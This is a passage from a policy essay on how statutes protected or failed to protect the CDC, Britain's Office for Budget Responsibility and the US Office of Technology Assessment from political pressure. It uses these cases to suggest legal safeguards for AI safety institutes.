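CDC's work on injuries had better legal protection than much of its other work. Congress authorized it in the Injury Prevention Act of 1986, and CDC opened a center for it in 1992. Some of the researchers studied shootings, and members of Congress who opposed gun control accused them of political bias.

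In 1996 Congress attached a condition to a spending bill that barred CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". This rider is known as the Dickey amendment, after the Republican congressman Jay Dickey, although Sekar notes that he had proposed a different one, which failed. The text did not forbid research. But Congress also cut CDC's budget by the amount it had been spending on gun research, and CDC officials learned that further cuts were possible if the work continued. They restricted gun research for more than two decades.

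In the 2020 fiscal year, Congress began providing $12.5 million a year for research on gun injuries but kept the rider, which some members of both parties had described as a useful "guardrail". The rider's wording had therefore always allowed research, and the threat to the budget was the main reason research had suffered.

By 1996 CDC was 50 years old and had helped to eradicate smallpox, but its reputation did not protect its research on guns, probably because the people who admired its work on infectious disease had no shared view on gun control. Etheridge wrote that year that hardly anyone had objected to the pursuit of germs in the agency's early days, but that its programmes now often touched on political and economic disputes. The 1986 statute did not protect the research either, because Congress can restrict with one law what it has authorized with another.

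### Pressure on publications

CDC's best-known publication is the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which in 1981 carried the first report of what became known as AIDS. In September 2020 Politico reported that political appointees at HHS had demanded to review its drafts about COVID-19 and pressed for changes to findings that conflicted with President Trump's statements. A Democratic-led House subcommittee later concluded that appointees had tried to alter, delay or rebut more than a dozen CDC publications and succeeded in several cases.

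The bulletin nevertheless continued to appear every week. Objections from staff helped, as did the regular schedule, because readers would have noticed a missing issue. The American AI center has no such schedule, so officials can more easily hold back a report without anyone outside noticing.

This protection had limits too. In January 2025 the new Trump administration stopped most communications from health agencies, and the bulletin missed two issues, even though the Public Health Service Act requires the secretary to publish weekly reports on health conditions.

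### A director confirmed by the Senate

In 2022 Congress wrote the post of CDC director into law. From 20 January 2025, the president's nominee needed the Senate's approval, and the director had to produce a strategic plan every four years. Congress did not give the director a fixed term or limit the grounds for dismissal.

President Trump's first nominee under the new confirmation requirement, David Weldon, withdrew in March 2025 because he lacked the votes. The Senate then confirmed Susan Monarez, a government scientist, but she lost the job in August after less than a month. She had clashed over vaccines with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026) reports that Kennedy fired her, but her lawyers argued at the time that only the president could dismiss an official whom the Senate had confirmed. This delayed her removal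 by a few hours, until the White House announced that Trump had fired her.

Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had wanted her to promise in advance to accept his vaccine advisers' recommendations, which he denied. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest, and employees gathered outside the headquarters to applaud them as they left. Similar protests helped Allen Astin keep his job at the Bureau of Standards in 1953. But the commerce secretary who opposed Astin had little at stake in battery additives, whereas vaccine policy was central to Kennedy's programme and he had the president's support.

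Kennedy had already dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices in June 2025 and replaced them. The committee's outside experts recommend which vaccines Americans should receive. By law, their recommendations help determine which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children, and more than half of American children are eligible. But the secretary appoints the members, so Congress had given the committee influence without securing its independence. That influence made control of its membership more valuable. In December the new members voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

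Senators had tried to prevent such changes when they confirmed Kennedy. WYSO's *Senators question Trump's picks for top health positions, including surgeon general* (2026) reports that he broke promises he made at his confirmation hearing. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, told another nominee in September 2026 that earlier witnesses had used "wiggle room" in their answers to do the opposite of what he expected. Senators have much less influence over nominees after the confirmation vote.

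The confirmation requirement may also have lengthened the vacancy that followed. Two acting directors ran CDC for almost a year, and the second also ran the National Institutes of Health. The Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general, by 51 votes to 44 in August 2026. None of the bills to codify the American AI center would require Senate confirmation of its director, and CDC's experience suggests that adding this requirement without limits on dismissal would achieve little.

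### What its reputation protected

When Schwartz took over, CDC had lost more than 3,000 people, about a quarter of its workforce, since 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In first public appearance, new CDC director vows to rebuild trust* (2026). She acknowledged that morale was at an all-time low and asked employees to tell her when they disagreed with her. Her deputy, Jennifer Shuford, a prominent supporter of vaccination, announced her resignation in October after about six months, citing her family. Schwartz was still director in November.

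CDC has formally kept its broad remit. The administration's budget proposals for 2026 and 2027 sought a narrower mission, according to Legis1, a service that follows Congress. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) still listed injury, disability and environmental health among the agency's concerns. But dismissals can narrow the remit in practice without any change in the law, by leaving programmes without the staff to run them.

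The agency's reputation probably helped it survive earlier failures, including the Tuskegee syphilis study and a 1976 swine flu campaign that vaccinated millions against an epidemic that never came. Its reputation may also explain why Congress responded to criticism over COVID-19 by strengthening oversight of the director. The British government responded to similar criticism by breaking up Public Health England, which was only eight years old. CDC's many budget lines and the laws that mention it also protected it.

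That reputation protected individual subjects, publications and people much less. The protection Carpenter described depends on broad support, but by 2025 Americans' trust in CDC had divided along party lines, largely because of the pandemic. An administration whose voters distrusted the agency risked less by overruling it.

Many of CDC's old supporters, including some of the states that had been its main partners since Mountin's time, also found ways to manage without it. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a childhood vaccine schedule that departed from the government's, and in September groups of states in the West and Northeast began to coordinate their own advice. These were sensible ways to protect vaccination, but they reduced the pressure on the administration to restore CDC's independence.

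A dispute in September 2026 showed how far that partnership had weakened. CDC declined to include Pennsylvania's first measles-related deaths in its national count, saying it did not know whether measles had caused the deaths or only contributed to them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution called the decision highly unusual, though whether measles caused a death can be a reasonable scientific question. CDC's social media account also shared a post in which Kennedy accused the state's governor of fearmongering. Officials who control an agency can use its name to support their side of an argument as long as the public trusts it.

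## Two advisers with statutes: the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Office of Technology Assessment

Unlike the CDC, two bodies with work closer to that of the AI safety institutes had founding acts. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes Britain's official forecasts of the economy and the public finances. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for the US Congress. Neither was given the power to make anyone act on its findings. The OBR is still operating after 16 years, and the OTA closed after 23, although Congress never repealed its founding act.

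### Ten months without a statute

Before 2010 the Treasury wrote Britain's official forecasts, and the chancellor, its political head, had the final say. Robert Chote, who chaired the OBR for its first decade, told the Treasury Committee that deficit forecasts under Gordon Brown had repeatedly been too optimistic, mainly because of judgements about tax that outsiders found hard to check (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

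George Osborne created the OBR by executive action within a week of becoming chancellor. The Treasury Committee's *Office for Budget Responsibility* says the interim body was set up on 17 May 2010 and had three members, led by the economist Sir Alan Budd, and a secretariat of eight. A minister quoted in Hansard's *Tuesday 6th July 2010* said its terms of reference kept ministers out of its assessments and let it publish at its discretion. But the OBR borrowed most of its staff, and City AM's *MPs warn over Osborne watchdog* called it an adjunct of the Treasury.

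Doubts about the OBR's independence grew within weeks. After press reports of heavy job losses in the private sector, the OBR published employment figures just before Prime Minister's Questions, when they were useful to the government. MPs accused Budd of "naivety" (O'Grady 2010, *Independence of OBR called into question*). Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Treasury Committee, thought the release had damaged the OBR's early reputation. Budd replied that there had been "no conspiracy or pressure" (Williams 2010, *Outgoing OBR chair denies political interference*).

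The National Audit Office's *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010) concluded that the OBR had reached its judgements on the November forecast independently of ministers and officials, as it had with the key assumptions in June. So the OBR seems to have been independent in practice before any act required it. However, outsiders could see who employed its staff but not how they reached their judgements, so the forecasters' legal position affected how much people trusted their forecasts. This counts against the claim that reputation comes only from published work.

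The OBR's interim members themselves wanted more distance from the Treasury. In July, Budd, Dicks and Parker (2010), in *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility*, advised the chancellor to give Parliament a role in appointments and move the OBR out of the Treasury building. Phillips (2010), in *OBR's success depends on its independence, say MPs*, reports that MPs added that the OBR should not depend on its leader's reputation alone.

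Osborne had already offered the Treasury Committee a veto over the choice of chair. According to the Treasury Committee's *Chancellor Writes to Committee about OBR* (2010), he then extended the offer to dismissals, so that the chair could not be removed "at the whim of the Chancellor". He gave up some of his own power but stood to gain from it, because investors were more likely to believe good news about the public finances from a forecaster he could not dismiss at will.

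### What the 2011 act gave the OBR

Parliament passed the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* that March, and the OBR became a separate legal body in April. By then Chote had replaced Budd. The act let him and his two colleagues, whom the committee had already approved, stay in their posts without being approved again.

The act requires the OBR to report on whether the public finances are sustainable. It must produce at least two forecasts a year and an annual review of the accuracy of its past forecasts. It has "complete discretion" in how it does this work, provided it is objective, transparent and impartial. The Treasury can give it guidance on timing, through a charter that the House of Commons must approve, but cannot tell it which methods to use.

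The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and can require officials to explain that information. Richard Hughes, who succeeded Chote in 2020, told the Treasury Committee that he and Chote had both "leant on" the OBR's legal powers from time to time, especially to get information. But the OBR also needs willing help from departments. In Chote's time it had only six macroeconomists of its own, while the equivalent of about 125 full-time staff in the tax, benefits and other departments supplied detailed material. The government has a practical reason to cooperate, because it relies on the OBR for its official forecast. Chote said that similar bodies abroad can have more trouble getting data if they only check a government's forecasts.

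The OBR must publish every report it makes under its main duty and present it to Parliament, but ministers can still ask for changes. In the Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016), Tyrie said that the chief secretary, a senior Treasury minister, had asked for changes to a forecast report that were not factual corrections. He thought the requests had done little or no damage but gave the appearance of a minister "trying to lean on the OBR".

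The chancellor chooses the chair and the other two members responsible for the forecasts, but the Treasury Committee must consent to each of them. Each can serve up to two five-year terms. The chancellor can dismiss a member only with the committee's consent and for a reason listed in the act, such as misconduct or long absence, and the list doesn't include producing an unwelcome forecast.

The act also requires the OBR to take government policy as given and bars it from examining the effects of alternatives, so an opposition party cannot ask it to cost a rival budget. Chote told MPs that 42 of the world's 55 similar bodies recommend policies, but the OBR does not. These limits deprive the public of some useful analysis, but they give the OBR less reason to get involved in election campaigns.

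The act gives the OBR little protection over money. The Treasury pays it whatever the Treasury "considers appropriate", on conditions the Treasury chooses.

### The mini-budget of 2022

On 23 September 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast. Hughes had sent him a draft on his first day as chancellor and offered to update it, but Kwarteng did not take up the offer. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and government bond prices fell so quickly that the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within another week.

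The missing forecast was only one cause of the crisis. Investors also worried about the amount of borrowing, and forced sales by pension funds pushed bond prices down further. But the government had no independent estimate it could use to reassure anyone.

Kwarteng did not break the 2011 act. It required two forecasts a year, not one with every large announcement, and the chancellor controlled the timetable. The OBR had a draft, access to government data and a duty to publish its finished reports, but these were not enough to get a forecast published on the day. It published one in November, and Hughes recalled that his staff had to work so quickly that the report was only 60 pages long.

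The act may have protected Hughes. Two days after taking office, Kwarteng dismissed Sir Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, but Hughes stayed. There is no public evidence that Kwarteng wanted to remove Hughes, but to do so he would have needed a reason listed in the act and the committee's agreement.

Labour responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before a minister announces large tax or spending measures to the House of Commons, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast that takes them into account. The charter sets the threshold at 1% of national income in any year, and Kwarteng's tax cuts were well above it. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must notify the Treasury Committee and produce its own estimate of the cost.

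The new rule exempts temporary emergency measures, which would probably have included the energy subsidies that Truss announced two weeks before the mini-budget. It also carries no penalty, so a chancellor could ignore it. But MPs would then know that the government had avoided scrutiny, and the OBR would produce its figures as soon as it could.

Parliament has also reduced one of the OBR's duties. The OBR explains that, since the Finance Act 2026, it has had to judge only once a year whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules. Ministers had to get a bill through Parliament to make this change.

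### A leak, a resignation and a long vacancy

On 26 November 2025 outsiders gained access to the OBR's budget forecast about 40 minutes before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to speak. PoliticsHome's *Richard Hughes Resigns As OBR Chair Over Budget Leak* reports that an investigation called the leak the "worst failure" in the OBR's history. Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December. Scottish Financial Review's *OBR chair Hughes resigns after budget leak scandal* (2025) reports that he addressed his resignation letter to Reeves and the chair of the Treasury Committee.

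Three days before he resigned, he had published a letter showing what the OBR had told the Treasury before the budget and when. Reeves's opponents used it to accuse her of exaggerating the shortfall in the public finances. There is no public evidence that she forced him out. But a chair can resign without anyone's consent, so rules on dismissal give little protection against pressure to leave.

The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) records that MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July 2026 and warned the Treasury not to expect such quick treatment next time. The committee can veto a candidate but cannot fill the post itself. A hostile chancellor could weaken the OBR by leaving posts empty, though in this case the two remaining members kept running it.

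The leak also made the OBR rely on the Treasury to publish its March 2026 forecast while it repaired its own arrangements. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, publicly stressed that the Treasury was not interfering. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, had helped investigate the leak. In November the chancellor approved him as a member of the OBR's oversight board, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026).

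Hughes told MPs that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate than the Treasury's old ones for the first three years ahead but less accurate for the fourth and fifth. He blamed the errors on larger economic shocks, too much optimism about productivity, and the need to accept spending plans that governments later raised. The OBR regularly publishes reviews of its errors, so critics can base their arguments on its own figures.

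Some politicians also complain that the OBR has too much influence over policy. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected calls for fundamental changes to the OBR's independence and asked for an additional ten-year forecast. There is also a financial argument for keeping the OBR, as Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) cite evidence in *The OBR* that such independent bodies help to reduce governments' borrowing costs.

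### Congress's own technology office

Congress founded the OTA in 1972 because it wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's departments. A Democratic Congress passed the act, and President Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. The office was meant to tell Congress early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies.

A board of six senators and six representatives, with each group split evenly between the parties, governed the OTA. The board appointed the director for a six-year term but could end the term early. Committee chairs, the board or the director could start a study, and executive departments had to supply information on request. The act barred the OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so its staff worked mainly with existing research and panels of outside experts. Its reports usually set out several options for Congress without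 recommending one.

By 1995 the OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Over its lifetime it produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other publications.

In the 1970s some Republicans thought the Office of Technology Assessment served the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chair of its board. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, did much to persuade both parties that the office was fair. But in 1984 it published a paper concluding that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles had little chance of protecting the whole population. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn. The office asked outside experts to review the paper and stood by it. Some conservatives still remembered the dispute a decade later.

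### The end of the money

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to cut the government, including Congress's own staff. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to close the OTA and thought the Congressional Research Service could take over much of its work. The paper also notes that critics had raised very similar objections before the office existed.

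One complaint was that the OTA was too slow. A full assessment often took 18 months or more, and Congress might already have voted by then. Defenders replied that staff briefed committees during a study, and that questions about energy, health or weapons came back year after year. Both points are fair, since a study finished too late for one vote can still be useful for the next bill on the same subject.

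Critics also thought the OTA duplicated other bodies. Its defenders answered that the Congressional Research Service mostly summarized existing knowledge and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mostly audited government programmes. Later events support the defenders. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that the GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 Congress had the GAO create a new office for science and technology, which planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. If other bodies had already been doing the OTA's work, Congress would have had little reason to build this capacity.

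The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. The board was balanced between the parties, but many requests came from committee chairs, and Democrats chaired every House committee from the OTA's founding until 1995. The office could therefore study a question fairly even when one party had chosen it. However, the act also let a committee's senior minority member request a study through the chair.

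Closing the OTA saved only about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, but it showed voters that the new majority would cut its own branch too. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman and supporter of the OTA, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version. The Senate disagreed, and the final spending law provided only enough money to shut the office down. It closed in September 1995.

Congress could reopen the OTA without a new act because the old one is still in force, but the office's staff found other jobs and the GAO took over part of its role. The House approved $6 million to reopen it in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. According to Sargent, a study commissioned by Congress did not evaluate a revival because the GAO was already expanding. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* mentions lingering doubts among conservatives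 about the office's political baggage.

### Which clauses protected the advisers

| Clause | OBR | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head | Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | Board with equal numbers from each party |
| Dismissing the head | Listed reasons only, with the committee's consent | The board |
| Access to information | Right to government information | Executive departments had to supply information |
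| Publication | Must publish its required reports | Could publish, but the board could withhold a report |
| Money | Whatever the Treasury considers appropriate | Annual vote by Congress |

The OBR's appointment clause works because it divides control between a minister and a committee of MPs, who have different interests. The OTA's board divided control between the parties, which protected the office from capture by either one but could not make the rest of Congress fund it. In David Lewis's study of executive agencies, fixed terms and rules on party balance, both of which the OTA had, were associated with longer survival.

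The Treasury Committee said in passing that Osborne's argument for the veto might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. The clause would be easy to copy into an act on the AI Security Institute or into the bills on the American center. Requiring a committee's consent would also be a better safeguard than Senate confirmation alone, because it would apply to dismissal as well as appointment. Susan Monarez was dismissed from CDC even though the Senate had confirmed her.

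The access clause is harder to copy. The OBR needs information that the government already holds, whereas an AI safety institute mostly needs access to models that belong to companies, many of them foreign. To guarantee that access, a law would have to bind developers, though a right to government information could still help testers get classified advice on weapons or cyberattacks.

A publication clause needs to cover timing as well as content. The OBR's duty to publish prevented ministers from suppressing a finished forecast, but the OBR published none in September 2022 because the chancellor controlled the dates. The OTA's act was weaker still, since it allowed publication but didn't require it. If the law required the American center to publish its main findings on fixed dates, an order like the reported one of June 2026 would put the center in breach as soon as it missed a date. The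 law could still let it leave out details that would help an attacker.

Neither adviser had secure funding, so the funding clauses cannot explain why only the OBR survived. The government needs the OBR's forecast for every budget, and Kwarteng lost his job weeks after trying to manage without one. Congress could pass any law without reading an OTA report. Most AI safety institutes are closer to the OTA in this respect, because officials and developers value their tests but rarely have to wait for the results. A legislature could change that by requiring an institute's evaluation before a government department uses a new frontier model for sensitive work. Ministers would then find it harder to cut the institute's budget, because their own departments would need its evaluations.
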